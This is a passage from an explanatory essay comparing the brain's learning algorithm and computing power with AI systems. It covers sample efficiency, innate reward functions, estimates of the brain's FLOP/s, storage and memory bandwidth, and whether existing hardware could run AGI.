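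Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses. Knoche thinks it almost certainly isn't backpropagation. Backpropagation needs error signals to travel backwards through a copy of the forward connections, and it needs many layers to update in step. Neurons have no obvious way of doing either.

He doesn't infer that the brain's rule is better. A rule for living cells has to work despite noise, low precision and little long-distance communication, while a GPU has none of these problems. The biologically inspired rules tried so far don't match backpropagation on large AI tasks. Researchers have also spent over a decade looking for something better than Adam, the standard method for turning error signals into parameter changes. Newer methods such as Muon improve on it, but by far too little to explain a gap of thousands of times.

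This is good evidence that replacing one update formula with another won't close the gap. It is weaker evidence against Byrnes, who expects a different kind of learning system. He thinks the brain keeps learning throughout life and uses a form of model-based reinforcement learning, and that the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. Researchers tested nearly all the failed replacements for Adam inside ordinary networks, so those failures are weak evidence about a system like that.

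Adam Marblestone runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone*, he suggests that in such a system, each area of the cortex may learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. It might predict a sight from a sound, or a laugh from both. A language model is built to predict only the next token, although it can learn to fill gaps in other ways.

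Patel asked why engineers couldn't train a model to fill in every kind of gap, and Marblestone replied that this might be the way to do it. The masked models in the BabyLM Challenge used a limited version of this idea and still learned far less than a child.

### Rewards that guide learning

Marblestone suspects that AI researchers have neglected loss functions. They usually choose mathematically simple ones, such as next-token prediction. He thinks evolution may have produced many specialised loss functions, which apply to different brain areas and switch on at different ages, so that together they act as a curriculum.

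He draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts with little knowledge and builds a model of the world. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reactions and produces rewards. The difficulty is that evolution can't have prepared anyone for podcasts, yet people feel ashamed of saying something foolish on one. Marblestone explains how inherited reactions can attach themselves to new ideas with the example of a spider:

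1. A primitive visual centre detects something small and dark moving quickly towards the body. The person flinches, and the steering subsystem counts this as bad.
2. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just before it.
3. The cortex has meanwhile learned what a spider is. That concept is often active before a flinch, so the predictor comes to rely on it.
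4. Someone says "There's a spider on your back." The words activate the concept, and the person is frightened without seeing anything.

The genome then needs to supply only a crude detector and a way of learning to predict the detector's effects. Patel compares a reward function to a line of computer code, and Marblestone agrees. A thousand such lines, at 40 characters each, would take up 40 kilobytes, about 0.25 per cent of the 16 megabytes guessed above for the brain's share of the genome.

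Marblestone's evidence is that catalogues of mouse brain cells list many more unusual types of neuron in the steering regions than in the cortex. He would expect this if the steering regions hold many inherited circuits, because each circuit needs neurons that can recognise the right partners by their surface molecules. The cortex can repeat a few types of cell because learning fills in the details. But the steering regions also control breathing, temperature and hormones, so the variety of cells doesn't show how many of them help people learn. Marblestone says he doesn't know the answer and that neuroscientists need to map whole brains to find it.

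Vision research gives the idea some support. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) trained a network with a separate goal for each layer, and its layers predicted the responses of three visual areas well. Each layer did best when the size and duration of its training videos suited the part of the image its cells responded to. But the goals were all versions of one general rule at different scales, which is much simpler than the long list of special-purpose rewards Marblestone has in mind.

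The best evidence from AI concerns curiosity. Knoche points to Agent57, a DeepMind program that received extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It beat the standard human score on every game in a set of 57 Atari games, including some where ordinary programs almost never find a reward. But DeepMind researchers later reported that it had needed nearly 80 billion frames, or about 42 years of continuous play. The extra reward helped it explore, but it was still far less efficient than a person.

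Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks emotions may play a related role. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he compares them to a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong, and a teenager learning to drive can sense a bad turn without an instructor scoring it. Sutskever recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions.

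One patient is weak evidence, since the injury may have harmed other abilities too. Sutskever also doubts that value functions are the main thing missing from AI, because a system without one could learn the same things, only more slowly. He thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. Knoche reports that Byrnes also attributes most of the gap to an undiscovered learning algorithm rather than to rewards, even though Byrnes supplied much of Marblestone's theory.

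### Skills too new for natural selection

Sutskever proposes distinguishing inherited knowledge from a better general ability to learn by comparing evolutionarily old skills with recent ones. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution may have given people very strong priors for both. He remembers that at five, after a childhood spent mostly at home, he could already recognise cars well enough for driving. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have provided such priors, so if people also learn those reliably from little data, he argues, they probably have "better machine learning, period".

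The test rules out some explanations, since nobody inherits knowledge of Python and no ancestor left more children because of a talent for algebra in the modern sense. It also fits the complaint that pretrained models need hundreds of experts to teach them a new skill. Sutskever cautions that neurons may do more computation than people think. If so, human learning would still prove that a better method exists, but copying it would be harder.

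The usual reply is that new skills reuse old circuits. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen call this neuronal recycling, and reading is their main example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, yet readers of very different scripts use nearly the same small area in the left half of the brain to recognise written words. That area lies among regions that recognise faces and objects, and it is well connected to the language system. Zeynep Saygin and colleagues (2016) scanned children at age five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in each child's brain at five predicted where the reading area would later appear.

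Baboons show how much of reading can come from ordinary primate vision. Jonathan Grainger and colleagues (2012) trained them to tell four-letter English words from meaningless strings of letters. Without knowing any language, each baboon learned between 81 and 308 words, and they answered correctly about 75 per cent of the time, but they needed tens of thousands of attempts. Recycling therefore explains where reading happens in the brain better than it explains why a child needs so little practice, though a child is also greatly helped by already knowing the spoken words.

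People have also adapted the skills to the brain. Mark Changizi and colleagues (2006) found that the shapes common in writing systems are also common in natural scenes, where they occur at the edges and corners of objects. Inventors of scripts, notations and programming languages presumably kept only what other people could learn. But learning these skills can be slow. An hour of mathematics a day, 180 days a year, comes to 2,160 hours over twelve years of school, and many people still leave without much algebra.

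Reuse weakens Sutskever's conclusion but doesn't overturn it. A prior that helps with both hunting and programming would have to be very general, such as an expectation that things have hidden causes or that complicated actions break down into simpler ones. Such assumptions would be almost as valuable to an engineer as a better learning rule, and could be just as compact. The test is strong evidence against a large store of specialised knowledge, but it doesn't distinguish a better learning rule from good general assumptions.

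### How uniform and adaptable is the cortex?

If the cortex is one general learner, an area that normally handles one kind of input should be able to process another. Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT tested this in newborn ferrets by redirecting fibres from the eyes to the part of the thalamus that normally relays signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Cells in the auditory cortex began to respond to light, and many responded most strongly to edges at a particular angle, as cells in the visual cortex do.

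In a later experiment, the team rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights they could see with the normal side. When the team then showed them a light whose signals reached only the rewired side, the ferrets responded as they had to the other lights. So the animals seemed to see with their auditory cortex, although their vision through it was less sharp than normal.

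Blindness provides a similar test in people. In those who lost their sight early, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille, and it contributes to the reading. When Leonardo Cohen and colleagues (1997) applied magnetic pulses over that part of the head, blind readers misidentified letters, but sighted people's sense of touch wasn't disrupted. Marina Bedny and colleagues (2011) found that in people born blind, parts of the visual cortex also respond to the structure and meaning of sentences.

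These results make it hard to believe that evolution built a fixed program for vision into the visual cortex, but they are weaker evidence that the cortex is the same everywhere. Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argued in 2023 that in many famous cases of brain reorganisation, the brain is strengthening abilities and connections it already had. The reading area fits this view, since Braille readers who were born blind use nearly the same place as sighted readers. This suggests that the area's inherited connections matter more than the kind of input it receives.

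Anatomists also see under a microscope that the distribution of neurons varies across the cortex, and they use this variation to map it (Kiwitz, Schiffer and colleagues, 2020, *Deep learning networks reflect cytoarchitectonic features used in brain mapping*). Byrnes can accept some of this variation, since in *Foom & Doom 1* he calls the cortex only "more-or-less" uniform. One algorithm might run with different settings in different places, much as engineers use one type of network with more layers for a harder task. But the algorithm becomes less simple as the number of settings each area needs grows.

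Core knowledge poses another problem, because if newborns can match numbers across sight and hearing, they must have some useful structure before they have learned much. A supporter of Byrnes's division could place this structure in the steering subsystem, which has its own visual centre that can innately detect faces. That is plausible for faces and threats, but less obviously so for abstract number.

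The comparison with mice is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the view that a small machine is enough for AGI. Marblestone thinks a mouse's cortex is similar to a person's in many ways, and that a fairly small number of genes may account for what is new in humans. He suspects that new social instincts strengthened selection for a larger cortex, because a greater ability to learn is more useful to people who can learn from their elders. A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons, more than a thousand times as many as a mouse's. If both run nearly the same algorithm, general competence also depends on size or instincts, and knowing the algorithm wouldn't be enough to show that a home computer could run an AGI.

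### Was evolution our pretraining?

A newborn benefits from a very long search by evolution, as people who call evolution our pretraining point out. But pretraining adjusts the parameters of one network and keeps them, whereas evolution discards almost everything each brain learns. A squirrel that has memorised where it buried its nuts can't put those locations into its DNA. Knoche describes each lifetime as one trial in a larger search, scored by reproductive success.

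Evolution can keep only what remains useful over many lifetimes and fits in the genome, such as how fast to change a synapse, when each part of the brain should mature, or what should hurt. Marblestone expects evolution to have put more into innate reactions and rewards than into the starting connections of the cortex. Engineers do something similar when they try many training methods, train a new network from scratch with each, and keep the method that works best. This is a closer analogy to evolution than pretraining is, although Zador's experiments show that a compact genome can also pass on some ready-made skill.

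Sutskever thinks pretraining is an attempt to replace both evolution and childhood, but he doubts that it has a true human counterpart. A fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, yet seems to understand what they know more deeply and doesn't make some of the model's mistakes. He also thinks evolution may have supplied things that pretraining doesn't reliably provide, such as the emotional guidance lost by the man who had trouble choosing socks.

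The result is small, but it could still have been hard to find. The combination of a six-digit lock contains only about 20 bits, but someone trying combinations in random order needs about half a million attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a single digit is right, 60 attempts are always enough. The combination is equally short in both cases, so its length doesn't determine how long the search takes. That depends on whether the searcher can detect partial success.

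Evolution has to proceed in steps, because each change must usually help an animal, or at least not harm it much, before the next one arrives. Knoche expects some of what evolution produced, such as curiosity, to be compact and fairly easy to rediscover. He thinks the more specialised drives took hundreds of millions of years of selection, and that AI developers would have to use some computing power to replace them by design, search or learning.

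Developers wouldn't need to reproduce every inherited drive, because an AGI can do without hunger or a taste for salt. Developers can also study brains and reason about why a method fails, which natural selection can't. But nobody knows which of these drives a person needs to become generally competent, so a developer could omit one that looks useless and end up with a machine that can solve puzzles but can't decide what to do.

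## How much computing hardware the brain amounts to

Step 4 of the argument is that existing chips can match the brain's computation. Published estimates of the brain's speed range from about 10¹² FLOP/s to more than 10²¹. If the lowest estimate were right, a games console would be fast enough to run an AGI, while the highest would require hundreds of thousands of the fastest data-centre chips. The computer would also have to store what the AGI knows and get it to the processor fast enough.

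### Counting spikes

Neurons communicate by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre to the synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the next neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, turned this into an estimate by multiplying three numbers:

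FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

- The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
- Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes a second on average. Many earlier estimates used rates near 100, but the brain couldn't afford them. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.
- Each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate. The low figure treats a spike as one addition, which changes the voltage of the receiving neuron by a set amount. The high figure leaves room for details such as the way that change rises and fades over some 20 milliseconds.

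The lowest values give 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s, and the highest give 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate is about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which he thinks is more likely than not enough to do what the brain does. He puts the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 per cent.

Other methods give similar figures, though he trusts them less. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the work of the retina with 10⁹ calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. But the retina may not be representative of the rest of the brain.

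Carlsmith was looking for an amount of computing power that would suffice, not the smallest possible amount. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If there are 100,000, that many must be enough to span the river, but a better design might use far fewer. He also assumed that the computer would have all the memory it could use and could move data fast enough. On that assumption, the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion and could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, was already fast enough in 2020.

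### How Byrnes gets down to one gaming card

In January 2023, Byrnes lowered two of the numbers in Carlsmith's formula. He used 10¹⁴ synapses, because the higher count assumes that every neuron has as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He also allowed only one FLOP per spike, since he thinks much of what a neuron does with its inputs may amount to simple logic, such as firing if a particular group of synapses is active at once. These changes give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is still within Carlsmith's range.

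He then argues that a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm wouldn't simulate neurons. Multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop takes far less computation than simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that writing the algorithm directly for a chip would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but he says he has no justification for that number. He also expects further, smaller reductions because an AGI doesn't need a sense of smell and because evolution never adapted the brain to doing science.

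Byrnes therefore regards 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming computers, performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Byrnes gave a 75 per cent probability that a single such card could run a human-level AGI at human speed, and he repeated that figure in 2024. By "human-level" he means able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allows people a few years after discovering the algorithm to make it efficient. He gives 85 per cent to the weaker claim that a gaming computer on sale in 2033 could run such an AGI at a fifth of human speed or faster.

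At the time, the median estimate among 108 people on the prediction site Metaculus was that an AI with human abilities would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 3,000 times Byrnes's upper bound. Byrnes suspects that they expected no important new algorithms, which would leave size alone to make up the difference. He concedes that he is most likely to be badly wrong if researchers miss one of the principles that make the brain efficient and build AGI with far more hardware instead.

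### How complicated is one neuron?

Carlsmith's formula covers what happens at synapses, but a simulation also has to work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so this might seem a minor cost. However, a simulation may have to update each neuron a thousand times a second, whereas a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The cost then depends on how much detail the simulation includes. These are Carlsmith's totals for 10¹¹ neurons:

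| How the simulation decides when a neuron fires | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The simple rule in most artificial networks, applied every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Eugene Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of charged atoms into and out of the cell | 10¹⁷ |
| A deep network trained to imitate a detailed cortical neuron | 10²¹ |

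The last row comes from a 2021 paper by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex and trained an artificial network to predict its spikes to the millisecond. The network needed seven layers to predict them accurately. Most of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapses that respond in a complicated way to the voltage around them. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

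According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. If each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition every millisecond, imitating a single neuron takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Imitating 10¹¹ neurons then takes about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is two million times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

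Human neurons may be even harder to imitate. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared networks trained to imitate human and rat cells from the same layers of the cortex. At every network depth, the predictions were less accurate for the human cell, which has larger and more complex dendrites (the branches that receive signals from other neurons).

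But the size of the seven-layer network partly reflects its architecture. *Parallel functional architectures* notes that four layers worked nearly as well as seven. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes a much smaller model, designed around known features of neurons such as slowly fading memories of past inputs. It matched the spikes of a detailed simulation of a cortical neuron with a few thousand parameters. With 5,000 parameters, the same arithmetic gives 10⁷ FLOP/s per neuron and 10¹⁸ for the brain. Even this is probably too high, because most of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, just above the top of Carlsmith's range.

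The hardware estimate also depends on how accurately a model must predict a neuron's output. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes earlier work by Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel, who needed a network of only two layers to predict a neuron's average firing rate. Nobody knows how often the brain depends on the timing of spikes to the millisecond. Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many cases but not all.

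Carlsmith also gives a structural reason to doubt that dendrites add much computation. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and then applies a rule that takes 10 FLOP to decide whether to fire, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron also has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 of the inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP rule before passing on the result, the total rises only to 1,120. Because dendrites divide like a tree, they can't have more branches than inputs, so under these assumptions the total can rise at most about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if the simulation has to recalculate every branch each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived.

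Dendrites can do things that a simple artificial neuron can't. *Dendrites and Efficiency* cites experiments in which certain calcium channels let a dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, which normally takes more than one layer of artificial neurons. This shows that dendrites have some computing power, but not that they have anything close to the power of a network with millions of parameters. Predicting what a system will do can also take far more computation than the system usefully performs. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to forecast but can't be used as one.

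### How much a person stores

Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores about 10 gigabytes of information or less. He reasoned as follows:

1. GPT-3 probably fits into about 100 gigabytes without losing much ability.
2. It knows perhaps 100 times as much as a person about matters such as vocabulary, insects and celebrity gossip, so a person's share would be about 1 gigabyte.
3. Such knowledge occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 gigabytes.

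As a check, he calculated that storing 100 bits a second for 25 years would also fill 10 gigabytes. That rate isn't obviously too low, since it is ten times the 10 bits a second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour.

In June 2024 Byrnes relaxed the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of people with exceptional memories. Kim Peek, an American savant, reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes estimates that their text would take up about 3 gigabytes when compressed, and that the total could be much higher because Peek also memorised phone books. The change matters more than Byrnes acknowledges, because an RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, which can easily hold 10 gigabytes of knowledge but not 100. At the higher limit, one card would be enough only if most of the knowledge could be kept in the computer's slower storage.

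Counting one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses gives 100 terabytes, a thousand times the relaxed estimate. Byrnes thinks most of this is duplication, like the visual cortex's many separate edge detectors. Synapses calculate as well as store information, so one fact used in a thousand different calculations may need a thousand synapses.

But duplication may not be the whole explanation, since a learner also needs room for ideas it hasn't yet confirmed. Byrnes thinks the cortex keeps track of a huge number of hypotheses about the world, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them builds up. An AGI that goes on learning might need the same spare capacity. Nobody has yet written such an algorithm, but he guesses that these hypotheses matter in less than 1 per cent of the brain's activity, in which case a computer could do most of its thinking with a much smaller summary of what it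 believes.

### Getting the data to the processor

A synapse stores information in the same place where the brain uses it. A GPU keeps most of its data in separate memory chips, and its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can fetch from them each second. The RTX 4090 can fetch 10¹² bytes a second, so it stays busy only if it performs about 80 operations on each byte. Companies that run language models manage this by fetching each parameter once and using it to answer many users at the same time.

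Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that a single brain-like AGI couldn't reduce memory traffic in this way. If 10¹⁴ spikes pass through synapses each second and the computer has to fetch one byte for each, it needs a bandwidth of 10¹⁴ bytes a second, as much as 100 RTX 4090s provide. He has estimated that training an AGI would take around 1,000 GPUs because of the memory required.

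The brain's sparse wiring makes this worse. GPUs are fastest at multiplying dense grids of numbers, but each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, so a grid of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. Cannell estimates that running the brain's network as a dense grid would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, most of it multiplication by zero.

The table compares two gaming cards with two data-centre chips, using Nvidia's specifications. The speeds are for 16-bit matrix multiplication, so the RTX 4090's speed is higher than the 32-bit figure that Byrnes uses. The last two columns are based on one byte per synapse and one byte per spike.

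| Chip | FLOP/s | Memory | Bandwidth (bytes/s) | Chips to hold 100 terabytes | Chips to move 10¹⁴ bytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 24 GB | 1.0 × 10¹² | 4,200 | 100 |
| RTX 5090 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 32 GB | 1.8 × 10¹² | 3,100 | 56 |
| H100 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 80 GB | 3.4 × 10¹² | 1,250 | 30 |
| B200 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 180 GB | 8.0 × 10¹² | 560 | 13 |

A single H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing speed, but storing one byte per synapse would take 1,250 H100s. If an AGI has to copy the brain's synapses, memory is a much tighter limit than speed.

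Byrnes replies that if a person's knowledge fits in 10 gigabytes, an RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second. He adds that most of this knowledge is dormant at any moment, which is why people often need a hint before they remember something. An AGI could likewise fetch only the knowledge relevant to its current thoughts.

As Byrnes understands him, Cannell objects that the brain may spread its knowledge over so many synapses because this reduces the computation needed to use it, so squeezing that knowledge into 10 gigabytes would increase the computation. Byrnes responds with a rough comparison to GPT-3, which stores its knowledge compactly. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process one token and learn from it, while a tenth of the cortex would use 3 × 10¹² FLOP in the 0.3 seconds that a thought might take. The compact system therefore seems to need about a tenth as much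 computation per thought.

That factor overstates GPT-3's advantage. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, which cuts the advantage to a factor of three. The comparison also assumes that processing a token achieves as much as a thought. It gives some reason to doubt that compact storage must be slow, but it can't show that a compact version of a human mind would run on one card.

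Cannell's figures rule out a home computer but not a company's data centre, and his 1,000 GPUs are close to Carmack's guess of thousands. Running many copies of one AGI would restore the saving from shared fetches, as with Carmack's 128 copies on the same machines. But if each copy kept learning from its own experience, their parameters would diverge, and they could share fewer fetches over time.

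### The computation in a human lifetime

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, and less than twice the eighteen years it takes to reach adulthood. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI systems, estimates that OpenAI used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 and that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4. The next table compares these training runs with thirty years of brain computation at various speeds.

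| Assumed speed of the brain | Thirty years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 10²² FLOP | 2,000 times more | 50,000 times more |
| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ | 200 times more | 5,000 times more |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times more | 500 times more |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 times less | 5 times more |
| 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 times less | 4,000 times less |

For every estimate in Carlsmith's range, developers have therefore already used more computation to train one model than a person's brain performs in thirty years. Some forecasts of AGI start from this comparison. It supports the claim that large companies have enough hardware, provided that someone finds an algorithm that is as good as the brain's and suits their chips. Even if sparse wiring cut the chips' useful speed to a hundredth, the machines that trained Grok 4 could have performed 5 × 10²⁴ useful FLOP in the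 time that training took, five times what a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs in thirty years.

The comparison is less informative about home computers. An RTX 4090 running at Byrnes's figure of 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s would take 38 years to perform 10²³ FLOP, or about 140 days if his unexplained 100-fold saving is real. Training an AGI on one card in a reasonable time depends on that saving, although running one at human speed does not.

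More chips shorten training only if the learning can be split between them. In principle, a thousand chips, each as fast as the brain, could do thirty years of learning in eleven days. Language models come fairly close to this speedup because their training text exists before training starts. Each chip can process different passages, and the chips then combine the resulting updates to the model.

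A child's learning is harder to divide among copies, because much of it depends on earlier learning. A thousand copies that each lived for eleven days would collect thirty years of experience in total, but none could build on more than eleven days of its own learning. Developers could instead spread a single learner over a thousand chips and run it a thousand times faster. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and the learner's surroundings would have to speed up as well, which is possible with recorded video or a simulated world but not with a robot arm or a human teacher.

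### Why training costs a model so much more than running

By age twenty, a competent engineer's brain has done about 20 times as much computation as it does in a year of work, because it runs at roughly the same rate throughout. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that for a human-level AI model, the ratio of training computation to a year's running might be several hundred million. If a model took 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run, the ratio would be about that size, because the training computation would be enough to run it for 317 million years.

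The difference follows from how developers train language models. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, while running takes about 2, because a running model doesn't have to work out how to change its parameters. If a model has N parameters, trains on D tokens and processes T tokens in a year of use, then

training ÷ one year of running = 6ND ÷ 2NT = 3D ÷ T.

The number of parameters cancels out, so the ratio depends only on the amount of data. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens that processes 10 tokens a second all year has a ratio of about 140,000. At the same speed, a ratio of 300 million would require about 3 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, or 2,000 times as many. Karnofsky's figure therefore describes a future model trained on far more data than today's.

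The contrast with the engineer comes largely from the same gap in sample efficiency. A person learns from about twenty years of experience, while a model trains on as many tokens as it would process in thousands of years of running. An algorithm that learned from a human amount of data would bring the model's ratio close to the human one, and anyone with enough hardware to run an AGI could then also train one if they were willing to wait.

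The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that humans have a low ratio of data to synapses because they die too soon, which fits Knoche's view that limited lifespans favoured large brains. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ synapses should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. That would take 180 million years at Patel's rate for language, and 360,000 years even at his rate for all the senses.

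Byrnes sees some truth in Shulman's suggestion but doubts that it is the main explanation. He thinks the brain's storage capacity is far smaller than the number of synapses suggests, and that the cortex learns too differently from a transformer for the rule to apply. He also points out that people often stop improving at a skill, which would be odd if their brains could use millions of years more training.

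## Whether better algorithms would make existing hardware enough

By most estimates of the brain's speed, large companies already own enough computing power to match a person's lifetime of thinking. They lack an algorithm that uses it as well as the brain would. Step 5 of the argument is that the right algorithm would make existing hardware enough for AGI. Its main support is an existence proof, since every competent adult shows that a system with at most 775 megabytes of inherited design, running on about 20 watts, can learn unfamiliar jobs from a modest amount of data.

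People draw three claims of increasing strength from this:

- An algorithm exists that is as general as the brain's and needs about as little data and computation.
- It would run well on the chips that people have already built.
- People can find it soon, using machines that exist today.

The brain is direct evidence only that such an algorithm exists. The algorithm runs on neurons rather than chips, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it.

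### Short, data-efficient and impossible to run

An algorithm can be short and need very little data but still be useless in practice. An extreme example is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction from the 1960s:

1. List every computer program that would output the data seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so that short explanations count most.
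3. Let the programs vote, by weight, on what comes next.

A reader of Knoche's essay pointed out that this method needs little data unless what it has to learn is enormously complex. But there are infinitely many programs to try, so it needs infinite computation. Only the estimates of the brain's computation suggest that the brain's algorithm needs far less.

Those estimates don't address how efficiently the algorithm would run on a chip. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell assumes that the brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second at its synapses, and that a GPU might need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s to do the same work because it handles sparse connections badly. Over 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, that makes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. After allowing for the GPU's slow memory, he estimates that training an AGI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, which is less than xAI used for Grok 4.

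### A home computer from 1995

Yudkowsky's remark that AGI might eventually run on a home computer from 1995 goes much further. A typical one had 8 or 16 megabytes of memory and a processor that ran at about 100 million cycles a second. At one operation per cycle, it would be 100,000 times slower than the lowest speed in Carlsmith's range. Its memory might have held the brain's inherited design, if the rough guess of 16 megabytes is right, but only about a thousandth of the 10 gigabytes that Byrnes first allowed for what an adult knows. The algorithm would therefore have to be far better than the brain's.

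Yudkowsky thinks this is possible partly because chips are fast. In passages that Cannell quotes, he argues that the brain can perform only about 100 operations in sequence per second, while a chip can perform a billion. When each step depends on the result of the previous one, a billion slow parts working in parallel help little, and one fast part can do the job with few resources. He also expects the brain's software to be less than 1 per cent as efficient as it could be.

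Cannell replies that a modern chip has almost 100 billion transistors and that running one operation at a time would leave nearly all of them idle, so chips, like brains, have to work in parallel to be useful. He adds that evolution had hundreds of millions of years and produced similar solutions in distant branches of the animal kingdom, so a vastly better design is unlikely. But evolution produced designs that suit slow neurons, so its results are weaker evidence about what suits a chip. A GPU can also do thousands of operations at once and still take a billion steps a second. The speed argument is reasonable, but nobody has worked out how much computation the extra speed would save.

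Video games and chess give some idea of how much more a machine can do with better software. Cannell says that game programmers reached the limits of each new generation of hardware within a few years, and that no engineer could run Unreal Engine 5, a modern game engine, on a GeForce 2, a graphics card from 2000. Chess is more encouraging. In 1997, it took an IBM supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Michael Hippke estimated in 2020 that the modern program Stockfish would play at the same level on a desktop PC from 1994, and that better algorithms had cut the computation needed about a hundredfold. That is a large saving, but a 1995 computer would need one a thousand times larger to run AGI.

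According to *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982, is almost certainly too weak to be dangerous, and the ten fastest supercomputers could almost certainly run a very powerful AGI. There is no accepted theory of where the limit lies between the two.

### Byrnes's "simple(ish) core of intelligence"

Byrnes makes a more modest claim about hardware and gives more reasons for it. He believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core", which language models lack, and that companies make up for this with huge amounts of computation and engineering. He would expect developers who wanted a language model to run a restaurant to collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or to build a simulated one for it to practise in. Restaurant owners don't learn that way. Eight billion people share essentially the same brain design and use it to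 learn many different trades.

Byrnes thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating what people have written, which makes them capable quickly but leaves no obvious way to go far beyond existing human knowledge. He contrasts them with the deaf children in Nicaragua who created a new sign language, complete with grammar, without having grown up with one. A language model trained without any grammatical text would not start to produce grammatical sentences. The example is good evidence that children bring something to language that isn't in their data. This could be a general learning algorithm, as Byrnes believes, or an inherited prior about language. Either way, the example doesn't show how much computation the children used.

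Byrnes expects the new kind of algorithm to reach general competence with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train language models in 2022. GPT-4's training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a thousandth is 2 × 10²². At the 16-bit speeds in Nvidia's specifications, that would take nearly four years on one RTX 4090, a gaming card, or about 23 days on ten H100s. Byrnes guesses that one gaming card could be enough, but he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, and guesses that training would take a couple of weeks.

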